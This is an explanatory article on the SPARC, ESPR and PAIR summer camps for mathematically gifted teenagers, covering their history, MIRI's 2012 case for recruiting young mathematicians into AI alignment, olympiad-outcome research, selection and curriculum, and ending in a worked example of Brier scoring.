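# SPARC, ESPR and the recruitment of mathematically gifted teenagers into AI alignment

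## What are SPARC and ESPR?

SPARC and ESPR are free residential summer camps for mathematically gifted teenagers. SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, began in California in 2012. ESPR, the European Summer Program on Rationality, grew out of it in 2016 and now meets in England. Both teach mathematics, science and methods of reasoning, and spend some time on artificial intelligence and its risks. SPARC's founders belonged to a small circle that took those risks seriously well before most AI researchers did, and they started the camp partly to interest young mathematicians in the problem.

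SPARC is a ten-day programme for roughly 30 students, according to its 2026 appeal for donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund. ESPR also lasts ten days and usually has around 30 students and a dozen staff, according to its *FAQ*. FABRIC, the Prague nonprofit that runs ESPR, also runs the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR), a camp of the same length and size that centres on AI. The table gives the 2026 editions as the organisers announced them in SPARC's *Quantitative rigor meets personal growth*, PAIR's *FAQs* and FABRIC's event list.

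| | SPARC | ESPR | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 22 July to 1 August | 26 July to 5 August | 22 August to 1 September |
| Place | California State University East Bay | Somerset, England | Somerset, England |
| Students | about 30 | about 30 | about 30 |
| Who may apply | high school students and first-year undergraduates | ages 16 to 19 | ages 16 to 21 |
| Price | free | free, with travel scholarships | free, with travel scholarships |

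Each set of dates spans eleven calendar days. PAIR opens on the evening of the first day and students leave on the morning of the last, so they stay ten nights. SPARC probably counts the same way, since its appeal has "ten-day" in the description and about 11 days in the budget. ESPR's FAQ lists the 2026 dates under the year 2025, evidently a misprint, since FABRIC's list has the 2025 camp running from 21 to 31 August.

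ESPR and PAIR both use a sixteenth-century country house with about 20 bedrooms, where students and staff live together for the whole programme. Students from any country can apply to both camps on one form but attend only one.

### The circle the camps came from

Applied rationality, the phrase in SPARC's name, is the practice of using probability, decision theory and the psychology of bias in everyday choices. One SPARC activity, the "Fermithon", is a bout of rough numerical estimates that trains calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches the same practice to adults. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, the write-up of a 2016 grant, describes CFAR's workshops as helping people avoid known biases and form better mental habits.

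CFAR grew out of the older Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. The two separated in 2012, the year they both sponsored the first SPARC. MIRI worked on what people now call AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. Alignment is one part of AI safety, the wider field that works to prevent serious harm from AI and also includes AI policy and the evaluation of AI systems. MIRI was most concerned about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

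The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had an obvious use for gifted young mathematicians because its approach was mathematical. Its line of work, called agent foundations, studies the nature of reasoning and goal-directed behaviour in order to understand advanced AI. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter*, which briefly reports on the first SPARC, also introduces a new research fellow, Alex Altair. His task was to make the study of "Friendly" AI (the institute's term at the time for AI that would be safe and beneficial) more mathematically rigorous, and he was working on a paper in decision theory.

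The camps also have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. Many of them rank the risks of advanced AI among the most pressing problems. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the camps' main early funder, supported SPARC and CFAR in 2016 as part of its grantmaking to that movement. In *SPARC applications are now live*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, a former student wrote that people around CFAR set up SPARC to get mathematics students interested in AI alignment and effective altruism, and that the focus later widened. The writer, who was urging others to apply, had attended only the year before, so this account of the founding is secondhand.

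The students often come from mathematical olympiads, which are national and international problem-solving contests for school students. The most prestigious is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In the Manifund appeal, SPARC reported that only three of the roughly 30 students in one recent cohort had been to the IMO.

### Timeline

For the European camps, the dates below follow the history in PAIR's FAQs unless another source appears.

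- August 2012: SPARC runs for the first time, as a week-long camp at the University of California, Berkeley. The Singularity Institute and CFAR sponsor it.
- 2016: CFAR runs EuroSPARC, a pilot camp in Europe on the SPARC model.
- 2017: The European camp takes the name ESPR. It meets in the United Kingdom that year and the next.
- 2019: Jan Kulveit, a Czech researcher on AI alignment, becomes ESPR's director, and a new legal entity in Prague takes over operations.
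- 2022: The Prague team, with more money, starts to run several camps a year.
- 2023: The team adopts the name FABRIC for all its activities. The first PAIR takes place in the summer.
- February 2024: FABRIC holds its first camp in Asia, the Asian Spring Programme on Rationality (ASPR), in Taiwan.
- March and April 2024: The Wandering Applied Rationality Program (WARP), a joint venture of FABRIC and SPARC, meets in Oxford.
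- July 2024: SPARC incorporates as an organisation in its own right, and gains charitable status before the end of the year.

The 2012 start conflicts with a statement by SPARC's largest early funder, Open Philanthropy. Its write-up of a May 2016 grant, *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC*, says that SPARC "has existed for three years", but there had been four camps by then. The first was reported in the September 2012 newsletter, and Chen recalls in *Things SPARC* attending as a student in 2013 and 2014 and returning as a counsellor in 2015. Open Philanthropy most likely counted only whole years, since August 2012 to May 2016 is three years and nine months. The newsletter is better evidence than the grant write-up because it dates from the month after the first camp rather than four years later, and SPARC also dates its unbroken run from 2012.

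The first camp already resembled the later one. Paul Christiano, one of its main organisers and by 2016 a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, told the newsletter's readers that it had drawn "many of the very best high school mathematicians" and had taught them about equal parts of LessWrong-style rationality and the technical basis of probabilistic reasoning. He also called it a success that would make similar programmes easier to run and give CFAR a good reputation in a wider community. He was describing his own camp in a sponsor's newsletter, so he had reason to praise it. His account of what it taught is more useful, because he had little reason to get that wrong.

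In texts from before 2023, "ESPR" may mean either the summer camp or the Prague team that ran it, which the 2024 announcement *ASPR & WARP* calls "the FABRIC team (formerly known as ESPR)". The team changed its name in 2023, before it expanded to Asia, although PAIR's history mentions the expansion first. The announcement for the February 2024 ASPR describes that camp as the team's first in Asia. Its organisers advertised it for Taipei, but FABRIC's event list places it in neighbouring Taoyuan, where a second ASPR followed in February 2025. WARP is meant to alternate yearly between Europe and the United States, but FABRIC's list for 2024 to 2026 includes only the Oxford edition.

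The camps' edition numbers are also inconsistent. FABRIC's home page labels PAIR the "third iteration" for both 2025 and 2026. PAIR's own FAQs correctly list 2026 as the fourth, since the camp ran in 2023, 2024 and 2025. ESPR billed 2026 as its ninth edition, but 2017 to 2026 spans ten summers, or eleven with EuroSPARC, so ESPR either skipped at least one year or counts its editions differently. A summer lost to the pandemic would explain this, but that is a guess.

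Both camps began under CFAR and later left it, ESPR first. In a later grant description, *European Summer Program on Rationality — General Support*, Open Philanthropy noted that ESPR had recently become institutionally independent of CFAR, which is consistent with the camp's move to Prague in 2019. SPARC stayed longer. CFAR was its fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and manages money for a project that is not itself a legal entity, and Open Philanthropy was still sending SPARC's funding through CFAR in 2022.

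SPARC registered as its own organization in 2024. Its first tax return, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition Inc*, covers 25 July to 31 December of that year. It lists legal formation and the award of 501(c)(3) status, the American tax exemption for charities, among the organization's work in that period. Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* records a grant made to SPARC under the camp's own name in August 2024.

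### How the camps have changed in size and length

Descriptions from different years give different lengths for the camps, partly because the length has changed. SPARC lasted a week in 2012. Open Philanthropy described it as a two-week programme in 2016 and again in August 2024, but the 2024 edition of SPARC's *Quantitative rigor meets personal growth* gives the camp's dates as 21 to 31 July. Ten days is the correct length for recent years, even where listings still give two weeks.

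ESPR has varied more in length and size. The 2016 plan for its predecessor, EuroSPARC, was an eight-day camp with 10 instructors and roughly 20 students. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality European Summer Program on Rationality*, the write-up of a 2017 grant, describes a planned two-week workshop for about 40 students. *ESPR 2018 Applications Are Open!* (2018), written by a former EuroSPARC student who was helping to organise ESPR, also describes a two-week camp. ESPR has since shrunk to ten days and about 30 students, close to SPARC's format, and FABRIC has grown by adding other camps.

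SPARC and FABRIC's camps together have well under a thousand former students, many of whom have not yet started a career. FABRIC says its alumni community, across all its camps, has almost 400 people, most of them still at university or younger. SPARC's total can only be estimated roughly. Its 15 editions from 2012 to 2026, at 30 students each, would give about 450 places. The number of people is lower because some students, like Chen, came twice, and it is lower still if the early camps were smaller.

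### Which students are minors

ESPR is for people aged 16 to 19, which includes both minors and adults, since the age of majority is 18 in England and California. Participants must be at least 16 on the day the camp begins, a firm limit that FABRIC attributes to the venue's restrictions. FABRIC directs applicants who have turned 20 to PAIR.

PAIR students are likely to be older on average. The camp accepts people aged 16 to 21, but its main audience is 16 to 20. Applicants aged 16 or 21 may face a higher bar because the organisers want a balance of skills and experience in the group. The age limits have changed over the years. *Apply now to rationality camps* (2023), which launched PAIR, invited students up to age 20. *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo apply by June 12th*, an announcement for an earlier season, listed ESPR as open to 20-year-olds.

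SPARC selects by stage of schooling and appears to set no age limit. Borderless' *SPARC*, a page in a third-party directory of student programmes, gives the clearest statement of the rules: applicants must still be in high school or not yet have finished their first year as undergraduates. Most of those accepted are in at least the 11th grade, when American students are usually 16 or 17. First-year undergraduates are normally 18 or 19. SPARC's students are therefore close in age to ESPR's, but minors probably make up a larger share of them because the camp is aimed primarily at high school students.

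Unlike ESPR, SPARC welcomes applications from younger students, according to the same directory, so a gifted 15-year-old who is too young for ESPR could in principle get in. The directory is unofficial, and it describes SPARC as two weeks long but lists dates that span eleven days. Still, its eligibility rules are specific enough that they probably come from SPARC's own application material.

FABRIC acknowledges in its notes for families that many students at ESPR and PAIR are travelling abroad without their parents for the first time. A staff member meets every minor at the airport.

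## Why did AI-risk researchers want to reach mathematically gifted teenagers?

MIRI wanted to reach gifted teenagers because it expected safe AI to depend on new mathematics and thought young people were the most likely to invent it. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, set out this reasoning in June 2012, two months before the first SPARC. Some of the people who ran the camp also thought that many of these students would probably become leading researchers anyway, and that the world would be better off if the students thought hard about the consequences of their work.

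### The 2012 recruiting argument

In *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser wrote that the institute needed researchers to invent new mathematics to make AI "Friendly" and to improve decision theory. It therefore looked for talent in mathematics and computer science. It preferred young people because he believed they were more open to radical ideas like AI risk, had not yet settled into careers and status contests, and were better at inventing mathematics, an ability he thought declined with age.

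The post belongs to a series on ways to "purchase" reductions in AI risk, and Muehlhauser put the cost of SPARC at roughly $30,000. That was about as much as six research workshops for four to eight people, at the $5,000 each that MIRI (2013) estimated in a strategy update the following spring, and a lot for the institute to spend on students who could not do research for years. Muehlhauser said SPARC would have no classes on existential risk, but he expected it to draw young talent towards "efficient altruism" in general. With more money, he also wanted to build a network of mathematically able people who would talk to promising students and always have a "next person" to introduce them to.

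The institute had already described the camp as recruitment two months earlier. In its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012), MIRI reported that several of its staff were developing SPARC with Paul Christiano and others, and called the camp a major step towards locating "elite young math talent" that might be useful in the institute's research.

In another post from the same month, *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that he hoped the institute might one day host a team of such people to build a safe AI itself. Members would need roughly the mathematical ability of an IMO medallist, and they would also have to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing AI risk. He insisted on commitment because a member who left for a hedge fund or Google would take dangerous knowledge with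 them.

He suspected that almost nobody met all these requirements, so the institute would have to create what he called "superhero mathematicians". Mathematical ability seemed to him the hardest of these traits to change, so his rough plan was to find people who already had it, train them in rationality and AI risk, and concentrate on the few who became deeply committed. The institute would then give the most altruistic, trustworthy and determined of those few a three-month trial.

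This plan explains the appeal of a camp better than the price list does. If ability is fixed but commitment can be taught, it makes sense to find able people as soon as their ability shows and start teaching them then. SPARC could find these students and give them some of the training in rationality. It had no classes on existential risk, so the rest of the teaching would have to happen through conversation and later contact.

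### A broader aim

Christiano made a different case in *SPARC*, an undated set of slides on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. He argued that the organisers could identify high school students with a significant chance of becoming top researchers, and that more thoughtful researchers would make technology more beneficial. SPARC would encourage these students, who were already very good at quantitative thinking, to think as rigorously about a much wider range of subjects, and might give many of them a head start of several years. According to the slides, the camp had added explicit discussion of the effects and ethics of AI that year.

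Andrew Critch, another organiser, made a similar argument on a page from around 2015, *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising*. He thought that mathematically talented young people often don't apply their analytical skills to their own lives or to the world. This mattered, in his view, because people tend to feel about the same whether a problem affects thousands or millions, and only effortful analysis corrects the error. He concluded that the world needed its best analysts to care about its biggest problems.

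The two aims lead to different judgments of the same former student. Suppose she becomes a senior researcher at Google and takes unusual care over the risks of what she builds. For Christiano, she is close to the ideal outcome, but under Muehlhauser's plan she would have been a loss, because he was looking for people whom Google could not hire away. A thoughtful geometer who never works on AI would also contribute nothing to the recruiting plan, but might have some value on the broader view.

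The recruiting aim is much easier to check, because one can count how many former students do alignment research. A few very good ones in a decade might justify the cost. Thoughtfulness is harder to observe, and a camp that selects thoughtful applicants will have thoughtful alumni whatever it teaches. When Critch was asking for money, his evidence that SPARC was "actually working" was that alumni had formed and joined student groups at MIT and Harvard concerned with effective altruism and the future of humanity. That fits recruitment into a movement at least as well as it fits better judgement among scientists.

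Christiano's claim also depends on what the camp leads people to do. Making someone more ambitious about AI could speed up the technology without making it safer. A commenter on *Reaching young math/compsci talent* noted in passing in 2012 that SPARC might increase the risk of unfriendly AI as well as reduce it.

### Was safe AI a mathematical problem?

Muehlhauser's whole argument rests on the need for new mathematics, and MIRI acknowledged that it could not yet show much of this need. In 2013 it divided the open problems of Friendly AI into mathematical ones, which researchers could state precisely, and philosophical ones, such as how to work out what humans really value, which were still too confusing to state. MIRI hoped that the philosophical problems would eventually become mathematical, as questions about probability, information and computation had.

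Its main example of a mathematical problem was the "Löbian obstacle". Suppose an AI accepts an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a successor that works the same way. To approve the successor, it must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, shows that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove this about itself in general. The AI therefore cannot approve a successor as strong as itself, at least by this method. The problem is precise, and a gifted young logician could start on it quickly.

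MIRI had some early success with this kind of work. At its first research workshop, in November 2012, four people developed a probabilistic logic that partly avoids the limit set by Tarski's theorem, under which a rich enough formal language cannot define its own truth. After MIRI posted a draft of a recent result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented within hours. MIRI took this as a sign that mathematics could attract academic attention more easily than its other research. Any mathematician with the right background could take an interest in a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's view of its importance.

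The case for recruiting teenagers is weaker if established mathematicians will take up a well-posed problem because it is interesting. The institute would then have less need to find future mathematicians at 16 and win their commitment. This objection applies only partly to the 2012 plan, because Muehlhauser expected much of the later work to be secret and dangerous and did not want outsiders doing it, however capable they were.

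Readers at the time doubted that the work needed exceptional ability. One asked why an ordinary mathematics graduate student could not do it, and which problems were unusually hard. Muehlhauser replied that he would like to answer with a list of open problems in Friendly AI but did not have one to give. When asked whether raw mathematical talent was the best predictor of the skill the work needed, he said he was not sure. He said the emphasis on raw talent was meant more for the stage when a small team guided by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, would be working on Friendly AI.

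A commenter on *Building toward a Friendly AI team* objected that the plan seemed to give the team one philosophical thinker, Yudkowsky, surrounded by mathematicians, and asked who would catch his mistakes. MIRI considered the philosophical problems the most confusing, and olympiads do not select for the ability to solve them.

### Age and mathematical output

The belief that mathematicians do their best work young is old and popular, and Muehlhauser gave no source for it. A commenter on *Reaching young math/compsci talent* supplied one, Dean Keith Simonton's 1988 review *Age and Outstanding Achievement*. According to the commenter's summary, mathematicians' output peaks in their late twenties or early thirties and later falls to less than a quarter of the maximum. But the average quality of each contribution does not change with age, and exceptional researchers stay unusually productive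 for their age even after their peak.

The same commenter then remembered having cited studies that found middle-aged scientists were the most productive, and was no longer sure which finding was correct. Another reader suggested that the findings differed because the studies with the later peak used mostly data from after the 1960s, while Simonton's review relied heavily on older research. If so, the evidence for an early peak may come from a period when young mathematicians had less to learn before reaching the frontier.

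Even if Simonton was right, his figures would justify recruiting doctoral students rather than high school students. Doctoral students are about to reach the peak he reported and can already do research, while a 17-year-old at a summer camp is more than ten years away from it. A student who attended the first SPARC at 17 turned 31 in 2026.

So the case for reaching teenagers has to rest on Muehlhauser's other two claims, that they are more open to radical ideas and less fixed in their careers. Both are plausible, but he offered no evidence for either. When a commenter asked whether he would turn away the physicist Edward Witten, then 60, he said of course not. The institute was targeting young people but was open to older ones.

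Another reader objected that students whose best credentials were an olympiad medal or a test score would need five to ten more years before they could do basic research. The reply was that those years could be used to interest them in rationality and existential risk, which is reasonable if the research isn't needed soon.

### Olympiad results as a predictor

The organisers had a stronger case for using olympiads to find talent, though the best evidence came eight years later, in *Invisible Geniuses* by the economists Agarwal and Gaule (2020). They matched all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000 to databases of doctorates and mathematical publications. They also recorded who had won a Fields Medal or spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an invitation that is itself an honour. Because they included every contestant, they avoided the usual mistake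 of looking only at famous mathematicians and noticing their olympiad medals.

Contestants can score up to 42 points, and the average in the sample was 16. Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants' later careers while adjusting for the country they represented and the year they competed. Each additional point went with:

- a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics
- 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations
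- a 0.1 percentage point higher chance of speaking at the Congress
- a 0.03 percentage point higher chance of a Fields Medal

A typical gap between contestants' scores is about 11 points, which corresponds to a difference of 11 percentage points in the chance of earning a mathematics doctorate. Only 22% of the whole sample earned one. Points on the hardest problems were more predictive than points on the easy ones.

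Agarwal and Gaule found that, among people with doctorates, an IMO gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of a top-ten mathematics programme. That figure rests on few cases, since only 0.2% of the contestants, or about nine people, won a Fields Medal. In a later paper with a third economist, they pointed out that the medal is limited to mathematicians aged 40 or under, which may favour people who show promise early.

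*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) largely avoids the problem by counting 126 major scientific awards given between 2010 and 2023. One in 56 IMO gold medallists had won at least one of them. The best figure among the leading universities examined was one in 862, for former Caltech undergraduates. It also notes that three members of OpenAI's founding team, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, had competed in science olympiads. This supports Christiano's case, because these contests had produced people who went on to shape AI without any help from a camp.

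None of this proves that olympiads cause success. In the *Online Appendix* to *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule acknowledged that a high score might itself build confidence or help students get into better schools, and that they could not test this directly. A recruiter doesn't need to know the cause, because a score that predicts success is useful either way.

More importantly, the studies measured success in mathematics and science, not in alignment research. IMO problems have known solutions, and contestants must find them within hours, without books or colleagues. Agarwal and Gaule pointed out that research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses, and that people can become excellent mathematicians without doing well at olympiads. Alignment research is even less like a contest when nobody can yet state the problem.

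A medal also reveals little about character. One medallist from another science olympiad, commenting on *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, wrote that they had not found such winners especially altruistic and that two former teammates were studying medicine "to make money". A SPARC organiser said in the same discussion that contests miss many equally able people, but produce fewer false positives than almost any other outside indicator before people begin research careers.

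Agarwal and Gaule's other main result suggests that a free camp might make the most difference to students from low-income countries. Contestants from these countries produced 34% fewer mathematical publications than those from rich countries with the same score, and received 56% fewer citations. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics. Lack of money, weaker universities and different career preferences could all contribute, and the economists could not separate their effects. Still, a student who would otherwise leave research has more to gain from a new opportunity than an equally able one who would become a professor anyway.

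### The case for recruiting later

Even if olympiads identify the right people, MIRI may not have needed its own camp. A commenter on *Reaching young math/compsci talent* asked why SPARC should be more effective than Ross and PROMYS, two established American summer programmes in mathematics. Each ran for about six weeks in 2012, while SPARC ran for one. Muehlhauser told the commenter to compare the syllabuses. He wrote that Ross and PROMYS did not teach what SPARC taught and did not put young students "into contact with us". He also asked how the commenter was measuring effectiveness.

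The commenter had no good measure to offer, but still argued that the existing programmes had very good teachers, long experience and much more money. MIRI could leave the mathematics teaching to them, then recruit some of the students a few years later. Another reader noted that SPARC's dates overlapped with the last days of three of the seven most prominent camps, so it was competing for some of the same people.

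Muehlhauser's reply shows that SPARC was different, but not that it had to reach students so young. A lecture series or a workshop for undergraduates could have provided the same syllabus and contact, and he confirmed in the thread that an undergraduate version of SPARC was planned if the institute could raise the money. The reason to start at 16 would have to be that by 20 the students had become less open or had committed to something else.

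The anecdotes on competition for talent conflict. In a comment on *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a silver medallist from the informatics olympiad described frequent approaches from quantitative finance firms and technology start-ups throughout four years of university. An IMO gold medallist from a smaller country had received no such call or email in 20 years. Early contact would matter more for the first medallist, because the second was still available decades later.

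### The need for human mathematicians in late 2026

In February 2026, the blog Computational Complexity quoted the Fields medallist Martin Hairer as saying that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" from AI, because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. The blogger agreed but warned that this could change quickly, and compared AI's ability at the time to an early-career graduate student's.

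By November, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude for about six weeks to prove a more general statement that implies the hypothesis. The proof, about 17 million lines of code, passed verification in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that humans and AI together would solve the problem around 2050.

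Proofs by AI systems undermine the assumption that gifted humans have to supply the new mathematics needed for safe AI, though they don't show that less of it is needed than Muehlhauser thought. If progress depends on solving a precisely stated problem like the Löbian obstacle, giving it to an AI system is now a faster and cheaper way to attack it than training a 17-year-old for ten years.

Deciding what to prove is harder. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem, but not that the theorem captures what people mean by "safe". Someone has to judge whether the definitions fit the real system, and it is obviously risky to leave that judgement to the kind of system whose safety is in question. A proof can also be verified before people understand it, as the Riemann proof was; mathematicians had not yet worked out how it goes when DeepTech reported it. In terms of MIRI's old distinction,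 demand for people who solve mathematical problems has fallen much further than demand for people who can turn confused questions into mathematical ones, and olympiads mainly identify the solvers.

In October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), two members of MIT's mathematics department, argued in *Mathematics of the Future* that mathematicians will still be needed to formulate questions and choose among them even if AI does most of the proving. They named AI safety as a promising source of jobs. They had an interest in reassuring their students, and they conceded that AI may eventually become better at choosing questions too. They dated their paper a day before OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems.

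Young mathematicians were already reconsidering their plans by then. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. The three researchers warned that the informal survey spread through mailing lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. Almost all the answers came in before OpenAI's release and the Riemann proof.

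In the written answers, one respondent's main alternative to mathematics was AI safety, if they became worried enough about existential risk and believed the move would help. Others thought the future of mathematics mattered little compared with the danger that AI might kill everyone. Brandenberger and colleagues published a random selection of about half the written answers, and only a handful were like this, so they don't show how common such views are. But they come from trained mathematicians who already know about AI risk and have not settled into permanent jobs, a combination that Muehlhauser expected in 2012 to find mainly among the very young. An organisation that wants mathematicians to work on alignment can now approach people who are able to start immediately.

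The delay before a teenager can contribute has also become a bigger drawback. If it takes five to ten years, as estimated in the 2012 discussion, a student at one of the 2026 camps would be ready for basic research between 2031 and 2036. In 2026, AI went from the level of a beginning graduate student to proving the Riemann hypothesis in nine months.

This change affects Christiano's broader argument less, because that argument never depended on a shortage of theorems. It requires only that some of the students will influence how people build and use AI, and that a camp can make them wiser about it. They could have that influence as engineers, founders or officials as well as researchers. The delay still weakens the argument, since most of today's students will not hold such positions for years.

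## How are students chosen, and what are they taught?

SPARC originally filled most of its places with students who had excelled in mathematics contests. Today SPARC, ESPR and PAIR choose students through written applications and interviews. They teach some mathematics, some psychology and a good deal about making decisions, and they let students decide how to spend much of the day. SPARC had no classes on existential risk in 2012 but taught several a year on AI and its dangers by 2016. Of the three programs, only PAIR makes AI its main subject.

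### From contest results to written tasks

In July 2012, shortly before the first SPARC, Muehlhauser wrote in *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012), a fundraising post for MIRI, that most of the incoming students had placed in the top 50 of the USA Mathematical Olympiad or done equally well in a similar contest. American students qualify for that olympiad through a series of easier contests, and the country picks its IMO team from the top scorers.

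Critch described SPARC as a camp for students "with top national rankings on mathematics competitions". On a page announcing a workshop to plan the 2013 curriculum, he noted that three of the organisers, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Yan Zhang, had competed at the IMO. Steinhardt was then a doctoral student in AI at Stanford, and Zhang, now SPARC's director, was a doctoral student in mathematics at MIT.

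Contest results seem to have mattered less over time, though the evidence is thin. In 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote that many of the students had scored highly in national or international contests. Davey (2018) interviewed Zhang for the Future of Life Institute in *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* and reported that most had won olympiads in mathematics or computing. But by then Zhang and his colleagues had also tried inviting excellent writers and original thinkers. Zhang said this had worked consistently well because these students brought something the olympiad students lacked.

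SPARC's recent cohort included three IMO contestants, which doesn't prove a decline. A country can send only six students to the IMO each year, so even a class drawn entirely from the American top 50 might not include many more.

According to Borderless, SPARC now asks for a written application and sometimes an interview, and does not require grades, test scores or letters of recommendation. Chen had already told prospective applicants in 2016 that they didn't need letters. Borderless says SPARC looks for students who are curious and driven to get answers. Applicants can presumably still mention a medal, and medallists will probably find a mathematical conversation with an interviewer easier than most people would.

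Applicants to ESPR and PAIR go through three stages, which PAIR's *Application process 2026* sets out:

1. Applicants answer basic questions about themselves, complete a task and respond to a couple of open-ended questions. The organisers suggest spending no more than two hours on the open-ended part.
2. Within two weeks of the deadline, the organisers invite a fraction of the applicants to do further tasks, which take about two hours in total.
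3. Those who do well have an online interview.

At the bottom of the form, applicants can credit any AI systems that helped them. Borderless' *The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)* lists a similar disclosure rule for the other camp. Disclosure depends on honesty, and applicants complete the first two stages at home. A take-home mathematics task is weaker evidence of ability now that AI can solve very hard ones, so the interview is probably the best check on how an applicant thinks.

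PAIR also expects applicants to know enough programming to write a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part that could contain it, or a simple data structure such as a queue. It tells motivated applicants that they can learn enough within days. ESPR doesn't require programming, and it invites people who are passionate about history, philosophy or economics as well as mathematics.

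Neither the ESPR and PAIR FAQs nor SPARC's 2026 appeal gives an acceptance rate or a breakdown of students by sex or country. Each camp has roughly 30 places, so its selectivity depends on the number of applicants, which the camps do not appear to publish. The sex ratio would be worth knowing because IMO contestants are overwhelmingly male, and a camp that finds students through olympiads is likely to have a similar imbalance. Figures by country would help show whether free places and travel scholarships reach students in poorer countries, where Agarwal and Gaule found that gifted contestants are most likely to leave mathematics.

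### A day at camp

According to SPARC's *Student life*, a typical day has three morning seminars of six to eight students. Most are discussions, and some are lectures or sets of exercises. Electives begin at one o'clock and other activities at three, followed by free time, dinner and a guest speaker at seven. Two rest days consist of outings and activities run by staff and students.

Formal teaching has never taken up much of the camp. Christiano's slides on SPARC give 30 hours of class over 12 days, or two and a half hours a day. The present timetable is similar. Three one-hour seminars on each of eight teaching days would total 24 hours, before any electives.

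ESPR publishes an example day in more detail:

| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Breakfast and "morning meta", for comments, requests and reflection on the day before |
| 9:30 | Bayes, a class on what to do with new information |
| 10:45 | What's stopping you, on why talented people rarely set ambitious goals and carry them out |
| 12:00 | Defense against the dark arts, on noticing manipulative rhetoric |
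| 13:00 | Lunch |
| 14:30 | Boggle walk, a walk spent noticing surprising things |
| 15:45 | Statistical street fighting, on misleading statistics |
| 17:00 | Activities led by students |
| 18:00 | Free time, then dinner at 19:00 |
| 20:00 | Lightning talks |
| 22:00 | Star gazing |
| 24:00 | Midnight mathematics |

ESPR describes its programme as "a couple optional classes each day", but its example day has four classes and an organised walk. Student-led activities might include Ultimate Frisbee, swing dancing, an introduction to Go or a session on Löb's theorem, the source of MIRI's "Löbian obstacle". On the last day, the students set the whole agenda.

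PAIR follows a similar pattern, with a few classes in the morning and projects or activities for the rest of the day.

### Three aims for the curriculum

Critch expected the 2013 camp to keep the three main teaching objectives of the year before, because the students had seemed to like them:

- mathematical tools for thinking about decisions on the scale of the world, such as basic machine learning and ways to evaluate public policies or charities
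- the skill of noticing standard cognitive biases in one's own decisions and other people's, for example when choosing a career or a project
- practice in productivity and social skills, so that students could fit into teams working on important problems

None of the three mentions AI risk, but they are not neutral. A student who learns to compare charities by their efficiency is learning a central method of effective altruism, even if nobody uses the name. The social skills were meant to make shy teenagers more comfortable, but Critch also wanted students to be useful members of a team.

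Christiano's slides group the topics more loosely into mathematics and computer science, "decision-making and being a human", and the world outside. The classes described below come from different years and both main camps, so no student will have taken them all.

### Probability and calibration

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. ESPR's class teaches it with a medical test, an example whose answer often surprises people. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a test detects 9 of them but also gives a false alarm for 10% of the 990 healthy people, or 99. Of the 108 people who test positive, 9 are ill, which is about 8%.

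SPARC's class on superforecasting applies the same rule to predictions about the world and trains calibration. Chen said he learned, among other things, to tell 90% confidence from 70%, a difference that a scoring rule makes visible.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is a common way to grade forecasts. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A student who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event occurs and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. At 70%, the two possible scores are 0.09 and 0.49. A student who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

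Suppose the student makes ten forecasts at 90% and ten at 70%. If she is well calibrated, about nine of her 90% forecasts and seven of her 70% forecasts will come true. The table shows her average scores and the score of an overconfident student who also says 90% ten times but is right only seven times.

| Student | Stated probability | Forecasts that came true | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
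| Well calibrated | 90% | 9 of 10 | (9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.09 |
| Well calibrated | 70% | 7 of 10 | (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.21 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 7 of 10 | (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25 |

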